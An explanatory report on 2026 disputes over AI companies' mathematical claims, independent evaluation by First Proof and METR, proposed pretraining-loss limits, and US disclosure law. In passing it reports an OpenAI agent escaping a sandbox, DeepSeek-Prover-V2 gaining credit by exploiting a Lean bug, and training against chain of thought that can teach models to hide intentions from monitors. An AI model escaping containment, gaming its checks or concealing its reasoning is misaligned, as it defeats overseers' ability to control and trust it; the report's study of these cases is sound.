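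Patel describes the hundreds of proofs as side quests to "hype up future model releases", but he judges the theorems separately from the companies' reasons for publishing them. Many readers let their opinion of one decide their opinion of the other.

Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new areas of mathematics, and replies that AI solved a Millennium problem without that ability. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he addresses a harder objection from Cindy Wu, that most of the work lies in turning a vague goal into a measure that a system can improve without gaming it. Patel answers that good measures already exist, such as how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game or how many open mathematics problems it solves. Wu's objection still gives some reason to doubt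 his dates, because someone has to show that a higher score means a more capable system. It also strengthens the case for alignment research, since a company that automates its research around a flawed measure may build systems that do well on that measure and little else.

Patel himself says that current models are worse than people at almost everything and that GPT-6 cannot edit his videos. His forecast depends on AI research being more like mathematics than video editing.

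In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who argued the other side, puts the chance of such an explosion above 50%. They agreed that either probability is high enough for society to need a plan.

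Kokotajlo and Erdil need not agree on what the plan should contain. If a precaution would prevent the harm and costs 5% as much as the harm, it is worth taking at any probability above 5%, so both should want it. If it costs 30% as much, Kokotajlo should take it and Erdil should not. The best reply to people who say that sceptics are leaving society unprepared is that a sceptic can accept every theorem and support the cheap precautions, and still have good reason to reject the expensive ones.

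### From careless publicity to careless safety work

OpenAI told the public that no one had made progress on ten old problems for a decade, and Anthropic said that people had done little more than write a prompt. A reader may well wonder whether companies this careless in a press release can be trusted with dangerous systems.

Inferring from a careless announcement that a company is also careless about safety is reasonable if both kinds of carelessness have the same cause. A company that skips a literature search because a rival might publish first may skip a safety test for the same reason. But a missing citation can also come from a small team that doesn't know the field, and then it is weak evidence about how the company guards its models. Nobody seems to have measured how well one kind of failure predicts the other, and so few companies build the most advanced systems that a correlation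 would mean little.

The individual cases fit the theory poorly. Anthropic's announcement of the HAWK attack was one of the best-handled of 2026, with early warning to the designers, working code and the cost. But Anthropic found the attack with Claude Mythos Preview, and Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a serious error in that model's training. CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, which safety researchers read for signs of bad intentions. If training also rewards or penalises what the reasoning says, the model can learn to write reasoning that looks harmless, which makes it much less useful to those researchers. Anthropic did this by accident in about 8% of the training episodes, and it was at least the second such incident.

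OpenAI provides a counterexample. In September, the same month as the quarrel over Navier–Stokes, it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a sandbox, an environment meant to keep it away from other systems. The company says the pause came "at a real competitive cost", though preventing the escape would have been more reassuring. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a post about both companies, reports that Anthropic had also paused some of its riskiest training. It quotes an OpenAI employee who hoped that next time the companies would pause "proactively", before anything went wrong.

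So incidents, pauses and training errors are much better evidence about safety than press releases are, and outsiders should use them where they can get them. But the habit of publishing first and fixing later does seem relevant to both announcements and safety. OpenAI revised its August manuscript within a week and repaired 14 papers within days of the October release. This is tolerable when the fault is a missing reference, but if an AI system has copied itself out of the company's control, the company may no longer be able to fix the mistake.

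### Companies' goals and models' goals

In their September statement, Tao and the other Fields medallists described the goals of AI companies and mathematicians as "severely misaligned" and said this was part of a wider alignment problem affecting society. Alignment researchers usually use "misaligned" more narrowly, to describe a model that pursues goals its developers did not intend.

One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether a perfectly obedient model would remove the complaint. OpenAI's agents did what the company's staff wanted when they proved the Navier–Stokes theorem, and the medallists would have objected just as much to a better-aligned model that did the same. By contrast, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 received credit for supposed proofs that exploited a bug in Lean, which its developers had not wanted.

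The missing citation in OpenAI's sphere-packing chapter could be the model's failure or that of the people who instructed it. If OpenAI asked for complete references and the model left out Stephen Miller's paper, researchers can work on the failure, for instance by training models with rewards for tracing ideas to their sources. If nobody asked, the people who wrote the instructions have to change what they ask for.

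Alignment research can do a lot about how models behave, but much less about a company's goals. Researchers can look for loopholes in the rewards, test how a model behaves when nothing signals that it is being watched, and build monitors that catch problems that training missed. They can also give outsiders better tools for inspecting a model, but a model that follows instructions more faithfully gives more power to whoever writes them. OpenAI acknowledges a further limit, warning that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it were vastly beyond human understanding (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

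The medallists' use of "alignment" points to a real similarity. A company that counts solved problems and a training process that rewards accepted proofs can both end up with more of what they count and less of what people wanted. But stretching the word this far makes it less clear who has to act. A company told that it has an alignment problem can respond by hiring more alignment researchers. That would be welcome, but mathematicians were asking the company for citations, access and a slower pace, which its managers could grant without any research.

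### Are the warnings marketing too?

If announcements of discoveries are partly advertising, warnings of danger might be as well. A company that says its product could escape human control also implies that it is extremely powerful, and any strict rules that follow may burden smaller rivals more than large ones. When Sam Altman called for limits on superintelligence on 30 November, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) compared the news to a satirical headline, since Altman runs one of the companies that could slow down. That comparison accuses him of hypocrisy. Calling the warnings marketing is a more serious accusation, because it implies that the companies exaggerate the danger or don't believe in it.

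The commercial benefit of talking about catastrophe is less clear than it seems. If such talk reliably sold shares, Anthropic would have little reason to play down the dangers of AI in its prospectus, as Zvi Mowshowitz thinks it does.

The companies have also taken steps that put them at some disadvantage. On the day of Altman's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. Landymore also reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. A company that only wanted attention could have published the essay and kept to its schedule. However, outsiders can't tell how much the delay set Anthropic back, or whether the model would have been ready to train in November anyway.

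People with no AI model to sell give similar warnings. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks there is a 50% chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Christiano wants the companies to pause work on better algorithms until security and alignment catch up, which would cost them far more than the publicity could be worth. The companies therefore did not invent the warning to sell a product, though people like Christiano aren't neutral. He used to work at OpenAI, and someone who has spent a career on a risk has reasons to think it important.

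The earlier arithmetic also applies to warnings. An insincere company would publish a frightening essay about as readily as a sincere one, so the essay is weak evidence of what its managers believe. Fewer insincere companies would accept a real delay, so a delay is stronger evidence. Even then, whether managers are sincere is a separate question from whether the danger is real, because they can honestly believe in a danger that doesn't exist or cynically advertise a real one.

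### A speed limit based on the companies' own figures

Altman's November proposal needs the same scrutiny, because it depends on perplexity, which outsiders cannot measure. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge quantity of text. Its loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. Taking a geometric average, a model with a loss of 0.90 gives the right token a probability of about 41%, which rises to about 50% at a loss of 0.70.

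On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published the company's internal measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed using them for shared safety standards. Developers would promise not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, for example with a better method than reading the chain of thought. Eight days later, *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made this a general principle. Limits on how far AI may exceed people would loosen as safety methods improve, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI did not say in the post where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen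 to a company that broke it.

The published figures suggest that the question is pressing. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line to them and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. But OpenAI measured the loss on a small, private sample of its own code, so outsiders can't repeat the test. Ord worries that the sudden change is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but does not rule it out.

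Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to collaborate, but thought loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems by being rewarded for good results. Kaplan illustrated this with OpenAI's models. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) lists those models with their scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

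| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights Kaplan's further point that companies under such a limit would have a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Kaplan would rather combine a capability score taken after all training with tests of whether a model can evade its monitors and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Companies would produce these figures too, but he wants outside auditors to verify them.

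Comparing companies is harder still. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, explains that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict the same 100-word passage equally well, with a total loss of 117. If one splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 170, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69. A limit of 0.70 would then stop the second model but not the first.

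A company could also exploit such differences. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a very capable model that gives zero probability to any token containing the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, so it would comply with any limit. Auditors would notice that trick, but perhaps not a subtler one. They also warn that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit held, and could advance suddenly when it loosened. They still support the proposal if a reasonable third party judges compliance.

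A company announcing a proof usually has an incentive to exaggerate its model's capabilities, but a limit would give a company approaching it a reason to understate them. The figures published so far are more believable than later ones might be, because no limit was in force and Pachocki acknowledged that they gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's progress.

The proposal could also do more for alignment research than any warning. At present, a company can release a stronger model whether or not its alignment work succeeds. Under the proposed limit, it would need that work to succeed before going further, which would give it a commercial reason both to pay for the research and to declare success early. The next disputed announcement might then be a company's claim that it has learned to monitor its models reliably, which Lean could not check.

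## Outside tests, disclosure rules and independent evaluators

Lean cannot check how often a model fails, how much people helped it, or whether its maker can monitor it reliably. Somebody outside the company has to check these claims by running the test, reading the records or seeing the evidence in confidence. Outsiders were already doing all three in 2026 without any law requiring it. Each method would have caught some of the failures since 2024 and missed others.

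### First Proof's first round

Mathematicians set up First Proof to regain control of a story that technology companies were telling, according to Johnson (2026), in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*. On 5 February 2026, eleven mathematicians posted ten lemmas, small theorems used to prove larger ones, from their own unpublished research. Using unpublished results guards against a repeat of the confusion over the ten Erdős problems, whose answers were already in print. The mathematicians had proved each lemma but kept the proofs encrypted for about a week while anyone could try the problems. The rules barred people from giving the AI mathematical help, according to Howlett (2026), in *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*.

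The people who wrote the problems could not guarantee that they were new. It turned out that a proof nearly identical to theirs already existed for problem 9, and an archived copy of Martin Hairer's website contained a proof sketch for problem 1, though the models failed to fill in its gaps. In the organisers' trials, AI models offered a confident proof of every problem, but only those for problems 9 and 10 were correct.

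OpenAI attempted the First Proof problems with an internal model. On 14 February Jakub Pachocki wrote that six of the model's ten solutions had "a high chance of being correct", and mathematicians soon pointed to possible gaps in at least one of the six. On 20 February, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI lowered the count to at least five and accepted that the attempt at problem 2 was wrong. Several others were still under review.

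The correction was prompt and clear, but the process behind the count was messy. OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising. They also asked it to expand some proofs after experts had commented, passed drafts between it and ChatGPT, and chose the best of a few attempts for some problems. The model was still in training. It could solve problems 9 and 10 at the start of the week and at least three more by the end, so the five solutions came from different versions of the model. OpenAI conceded that the process was "not as clean as we would like". Nobody graded the round formally. Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organisers, later estimated that AI had solved between six and eight of the problems.

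### The graded round of March to June

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round, in which the organisers ran every test themselves. Contributors supplied each problem with an unpublished proof of at most eight pages. They promised not to discuss the problems with any AI system that might keep the data, and not to work for AI companies between March and September. After giving the candidate problems to several public models, the organisers dropped two. One followed immediately from a published result, and the other could be quickly derived from a paper that an AI search had found.

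Each competing system had to use publicly available models, take all ten problems at once and finish within 24 hours with no further human input. First Proof ran the systems on computers it controlled and published the logs. It gave the solutions animal names to hide which system had written them, and at least two referees read each solution. A solution passed if the editors judged it essentially flawless or needing only minor revisions.

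| System | Main model | Solutions that passed | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 of 9 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 10 | about $1,014 |

Together, the systems produced passing solutions to seven problems. The difference between scores of five and six means little, because a system that solves half of such problems on average will score four, five or six out of ten about two-thirds of the time. Technical faults also affected the scores. Errors in OpenAI's service stopped ProofCouncil from answering problem 6, and timeouts corrupted part of the Princeton run. The differences in cost are much clearer. OpenAI's plain model cost about $23 per passing solution and ProofCouncil about $530, although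 ProofCouncil solved two problems that the plain model did not.

Contributors had also recorded in advance how hard each problem had been for them. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy had worked seriously on problem 6 for four or five months, and two systems solved it with essentially no flaws. Larry Guth had spent a third of his working time on problem 4 for about two weeks, and no system made substantial progress on it. The time people have spent on a problem is therefore a poor guide to how hard it will be for AI, including when a company announces that the problem had been open for decades.

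The referees also found citation errors, which proof checkers do not check for. Nine of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's ten solutions had missing or incorrect references. On problem 4, it relied on a theorem equivalent to the one it was supposed to prove, and credited that theorem to a paper by Guth that does not contain it. All three passing solutions to problem 2 followed a recent paper by Richard Schwartz. Two of them did not cite it, even though they reused his labels for points. One referee, evidently Schwartz himself, found the omission "pretty shocking".

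First Proof passed those solutions anyway, because it had told referees not to mark a correct proof below "minor revisions" for bad references. A pass therefore means the mathematics is right or easily repaired, but a journal might still reject the paper. The reports are public, so readers can see both judgements. Such a referee would probably have spotted the missing sphere-packing citation in August.

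First Proof could not have tested the model behind the August results, however, because it accepted only models that the public could use. That rule lets others repeat the experiment, but most of the disputed announcements of 2026 were about internal models. Scores also go out of date quickly. The best system received passing grades on six problems in June, and by October another had solved nine of ten. Since the organisers supply the questions, the test doesn't measure whether AI can find good ones, a skill that Abouzaid and colleagues consider at least as important as answering them.

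### Seven things to disclose

When outsiders cannot run a model, they need records of how the company ran it. AGMAI asked for many such records in September. First Proof had earlier asked participants in an informal summer experiment for a complete transcript, including what people did, and a record of the resources used.

Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry met for a summit at Harvard on 22 and 23 October. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) suggests that large groups could state who did the investigation, analysis, validation and writing, as laboratory scientists do. Where the roles are unclear, the authors should understand the paper in detail and take responsibility for its claims together. According to the report, neither formal nor AI-based checking replaces that responsibility. Under this standard, OpenAI's papers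 of October 2026 would have needed people willing to accept responsibility for them.

These proposals, and the disputes themselves, suggest a checklist short enough to print under any announcement.

| Item | What the company would publish | A failure or doubt it would have addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | Every problem tried, the number of attempts at each, and the failures | Ten results in August with no count of failures |
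| Prompts | The exact text, with dates | When OpenAI's agents received the forced version of Navier–Stokes |
| Human help | Who chose, guided, selected and rewrote, for each result | Anthropic's claim that its scientists only wrote a prompt and did the lab work |
| Compute | The settings and the total cost, including failed attempts | The undisclosed "aggressive" settings behind o3's score |
| Literature search | What the company searched for, who read the results, and the closest earlier work | The uncited 2016 paper on sphere packing |
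| Data sources | What the model could look up, and whether users' unpublished work could have entered its training | The questions from Thom, Buckmaster and Mestre |
| Corrections | A dated list of changes, with the old wording | The "no progress" sentence, for readers who saw only the first version |

OpenAI's February entry shows what the checklist would have changed. The company did well on the first item by publishing all ten attempts, including the failures, but it didn't say how many tries each problem took. The prompts in its appendix were examples meant to simulate what staff had typed, not the originals. It described human help only for the batch as a whole. A record for each problem would have shown which of the "at least five" proofs the model found alone and which it completed with expert comments. Only the first kind met First Proof's rules. A note on earlier work would have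 told readers that an almost identical proof of problem 9, one of the five, already existed. So at most four of the five were both new and within the rules, and readers couldn't tell whether the number was lower. OpenAI could have supplied all this information without revealing how it trained the model.

A company could fill in the form dishonestly. Outsiders can repeat a literature search and compare old versions of a web page, but they can't confirm a count of failures on an internal model. The form would still help, because it would replace silence about failures with a definite claim, such as "we tried 40 problems", that a former employee or a leaked log could show to be false.

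The Harvard summit also proposed changing what mathematicians reward. Under its proposals, the profession would stop placing the most value on the first proof of a result, especially when AI tools can produce the argument with little work. It would also give credit for partial progress that an AI result overtakes, and for turning a verified AI proof into readable mathematics. Mathematicians would then lose less when a company proves a theorem before they do, but companies that want to impress investors would have just as much reason to hurry.

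The summit also suggested that departments consider accepting research statements that omit future plans. Job applicants would then not have to give a list of promising problems to readers who could paste it into a chatbot.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Companies will not publish some of the most useful records, such as training methods and users' conversations. An independent evaluator, an outside organisation that tests a company's models or examines its evidence, can sometimes see these records in confidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety evidence could help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. The company therefore gave a team from METR, a non-profit evaluator, access similar to an employee's.

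METR had already shown that this kind of review can find mistakes. In February Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed in May but judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its conclusion on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

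The terms of access affect how much a review is worth. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of Anthropic's August report, and Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But if a company can suppress reviews it dislikes, the public sees a selection that favors the company. For the larger study that followed, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it.

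METR published that study on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work behind it. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and examined data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

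METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3, so the past year may have brought anywhere from 16 months to three years of progress at the old pace. In the main measurement, scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. The two figures differ either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to such tests than its rivals' models. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the speed-up.

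### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

On the same day, METR published a second document about how Anthropic had described this acceleration in August. Publicly, the company had written that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less confident in the private version of the report. Its central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. From numbers in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and said that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

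The public sentence was true, but it suggested a safety margin that the data did not support, because the estimate was just below the limit and too uncertain to distinguish from it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says it is plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

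Most of the disputed announcements made an AI sound more capable than the evidence showed. In August Anthropic made the opposite error and understated what its AI could do. A company has an obvious reason to understate a result when a higher number might oblige it to take precautions. No referee or proof checker could have noticed the error, because the mismatch was between a public document and a private one.

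### What confidential access can establish

Competent people at METR with no stake in Anthropic saw its internal data and broadly agreed that the acceleration was real, which is much better evidence than the company's word alone. But the redactions cover most of METR's best evidence, because Anthropic wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

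The gaps matter more than they would in a financial audit, which can be done in private because the accounting rules are already agreed. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure about it. A second team might interpret that evidence differently, but it can't see it. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and that companies don't make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Cotra fears that if evaluators reach their verdicts by private judgement, the field will never develop proper safety standards.

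Even so, METR's report led many people to expect powerful AI sooner, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI building better AI.) These people changed their forecasts partly because of evidence they had not seen. That can be reasonable, just as it is for patients to rely on a specialist's reading of a scan, but a mistake by METR would mislead everyone who relied on its report.

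Confidential access works better when the question has a definite answer. An evaluator with access to OpenAI's records could check the dates on the Navier–Stokes prompts and search the training data for passages from Tristan Buckmaster's drafts. It could publish what it found without exposing anyone's private work or OpenAI's methods. It could also count the failures behind a batch of proofs. The evaluator would have to make sure it had seen all the relevant records, which is easier during eleven weeks inside a company than from documents the company has selected.

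### Checks inside the company

A company could prevent some errors without outsiders by requiring someone who knows the subject and did not work on the project to approve any post that claims a discovery, including posts on employees' own accounts. That reviewer would have stopped Kevin Weil's post about the Erdős problems within minutes by comparing it with his colleague's more careful one. The rule would not have helped with the 25% score for o3, because nobody has shown that claim to be false.

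The company could also separate its research reports from its publicity. OpenAI's February post combined a correction with a researcher's delight at watching a model "get tangibly smarter day by day" and a promise of new capabilities in future products. But separation can make things worse, as it did in August, when OpenAI credited Kun and Thom in the manuscript and then wrote on the web page that there had been no progress. Before the company publishes any publicity, the researchers should have to confirm that the research report supports every claim in it.

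Of the possible controls, published corrections have the clearest examples. OpenAI named the failed problem in February and kept a public record of its October repairs. METR went further in May by publishing its original review of Anthropic's February report alongside an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. AI companies may have internal rules on approving posts or separating publicity from research, but outsiders can hold them only to the rules they publish.

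### Delay, leaks and the experts' time

Careful checking takes time, and models keep improving while it happens. If METR's central estimate is right, Anthropic made as much progress during METR's eleven weeks there as it would have made in about five months at its earlier pace. An announcement of a single theorem goes out of date more slowly, so a company loses little by waiting for a literature search unless a rival is close behind.

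Each additional reader also increases the risk of a leak. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models in March, and in May had tried to reach internal data through a part of its network left exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses. First Proof's precautions against leaks prevented it from trying its candidate problems on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro beforehand, because OpenAI did not offer that model with a guarantee of zero data retention.

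Experts' time is the hardest thing to secure. First Proof's 30 referees met for two days, or about one and a half working days for each of the 39 solutions, none longer than 12 pages. At the same rate, the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October would need about 1,100 working days, or five years of one person's work, and the zeta proof alone runs to 199 pages. The Harvard summit's proposals may, by its own account, place greater burdens on faculty for a while, and AGMAI's nine members advise companies without pay.

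AI companies could afford to pay referees. At an assumed $1,000 a day, refereeing the October papers would cost about $1.1 million, which is within the estimated cost range of the computing that produced them. But in a narrow field, only a few people may be able to judge a proof, and refereeing a company's papers would take time from their students and their own research.

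## Legal duties on what companies may say

No law in the United States or the European Union specifically requires a company to cite earlier work or disclose how many of its attempts failed when it announces a proof. Several laws punish false statements, but they mostly protect investors, customers or people whom a dangerous model might harm. A mathematician whose paper OpenAI doesn't cite isn't in any of these groups. Copyright doesn't help either, because it covers the wording of a proof and not the idea.

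### What a company owes its investors

The main US rule against investment fraud is Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 1942. It forbids false statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling any security. It also forbids leaving out a material fact if the omission makes the rest of the statement misleading. The rule covers private companies, so it already applies when OpenAI sells shares to private investors. Whoever brings the case has to show that the speaker knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about whether it was.

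Under a Supreme Court test from 1976, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it significantly changed the total mix of information. Wrongly claiming to have proved a theorem first might have little effect on the share value of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A false claim that the company's AI works without human help is more likely to be material, especially if the company's plans depend on AI taking over its research.

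In 2024 the Supreme Court confirmed that pure silence doesn't break this part of Rule 10b-5, although a half-truth can. If a company announces only that it solved ten problems, an investor would struggle to show that the announcement was misleading, even if the company had failed on hundreds of others. If it adds that each solution cost $200 but leaves out what the failures cost, it has probably told a half-truth. Courts also dismiss vague praise as "puffery", which gives companies wide latitude to call a result a breakthrough.

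Predictions get extra protection under a 1995 law. Investors generally can't sue over a prediction if the company labels it as one and adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if they can't prove that the speaker knew it was false. This could protect a claim that a company's next model will make scientific discoveries, but not a claim that its current model has already made one. The SEC can still sue over predictions, and the law protects only companies that already report to the SEC. It also excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering, although courts sometimes excuse those too if the prospectus contains specific warnings.

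If a company sells shares under a registration statement that contains a materially false claim, buyers can sue without proving that anyone meant to mislead them, and the company can't defend itself by showing that it was careful. Anthropic has faced this liability since its November listing, and OpenAI will face it when it lists. Blog posts are usually not part of the registration statement, so the same exaggeration is much riskier in a prospectus than on a research page.

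### Four companies that overstated their AI

"AI washing" is regulators' term for a company misleading investors or customers about what its AI does. The companies in the four cases below settled without admitting wrongdoing.

| Company, regulator and year | Claim | What the regulator found or alleged | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, SEC, 2024 | Its AI used clients' data to predict which companies would do well | It did not have this capability | $225,000 |
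| Global Predictions, SEC, 2024 | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | The claim was false | $175,000 |
| Presto Automation, SEC, 2025 | Its drive-through AI removed the need for people to take orders | The vast majority of orders needed human help | No fine, but an order not to break the rules again |
| Workado, Federal Trade Commission, 2025 | Its tool detected AI-written text with 98% accuracy | An independent test on general writing found 53% | No fine, but it must have evidence for future claims |

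Delphia and Global Predictions were investment advisers, which face stricter advertising rules than other companies. Presto's case is closer to the research disputes because it also concerned how much people had helped the AI. Workers abroad were correcting or entering most of the orders. Anthropic likewise understated what its scientists had done to find the ART enzyme system, but it had no customers for ART. Restaurants were buying Presto's product to save on staff, so the human help directly affected what Presto could earn.

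The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. Under a policy it adopted in the 1980s, an advertiser needs a reasonable basis for any objective claim before publishing it. How much evidence counts as reasonable depends on the product, the harm if the claim is wrong, the cost of testing and what experts in the field would expect. A company that advertises a particular level of proof must have at least that level. An advertiser that publishes a claim without evidence can therefore break the rule even if the claim turns out to be true.

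The FTC alleged that Workado had trained its detector to recognise AI text only in academic writing, then sold it for use on all kinds of text. OpenAI's 25% score on FrontierMath raises a similar issue, because the version of o3 that customers later received scored about 10%. But OpenAI had said the higher score came from an unreleased model. Repeating that score in an advertisement for the released version, without explaining the difference, would have been much harder to defend.

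The FTC has also taken an interest in the largest AI developers. In *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, Duball describes reports in the autumn of 2026 that the agency was likely to escalate a probe of OpenAI and others. The article is about cybersecurity, and there is no sign that the FTC is examining claims about mathematics.

### California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophe

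California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", which train models with more than 10^26 computing operations (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It bars them from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and not mislead people about whether they are following it.

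A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. Investors' losses on their shares don't count as damage. The ban covers overstating risk as well as understating it, so a company could break it by inventing a catastrophic danger to make its model sound powerful.

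SB 53's ban on misleading statements exempts any statement that a company made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances. A California State Assembly analysis lists this exemption among the amendments that narrowed the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty, which was $10 million and is now $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and the penalty clause covers only large developers. The ban also applies to smaller developers, but they face no fine under that clause.

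The law also protects employees who report violations, including misleading statements, but only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments for narrowing this protection. Covered employees can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. If a worker shows that reporting probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the worker anyway. Other staff can use California's general whistleblower law to report a violation. Neither law would obviously help a researcher who told a journalist that a press release had left out failed proofs.

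### The allegation over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came within weeks. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports that the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking that policy. The framework called for safeguards against a high-risk model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release.

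OpenAI denied it, saying the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed the model lacked this autonomy, based on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

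SB 53's good-faith exemption covers what a company says about its compliance, so a sincere and reasonable misreading could excuse OpenAI's statement that it had followed its rules. The law has no such exemption for failing to follow them. If a court agreed with Calvin's reading, OpenAI could owe a penalty even if it had believed its own interpretation. However, companies write these frameworks themselves, and a vaguely worded promise is harder to break.

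The case also shows how an executive's summary can omit a qualification. Sam Altman said that the model was the first to reach the high category, but OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says that the company was treating it as high-risk as a precaution and had no "definitive evidence" that it reached the threshold.

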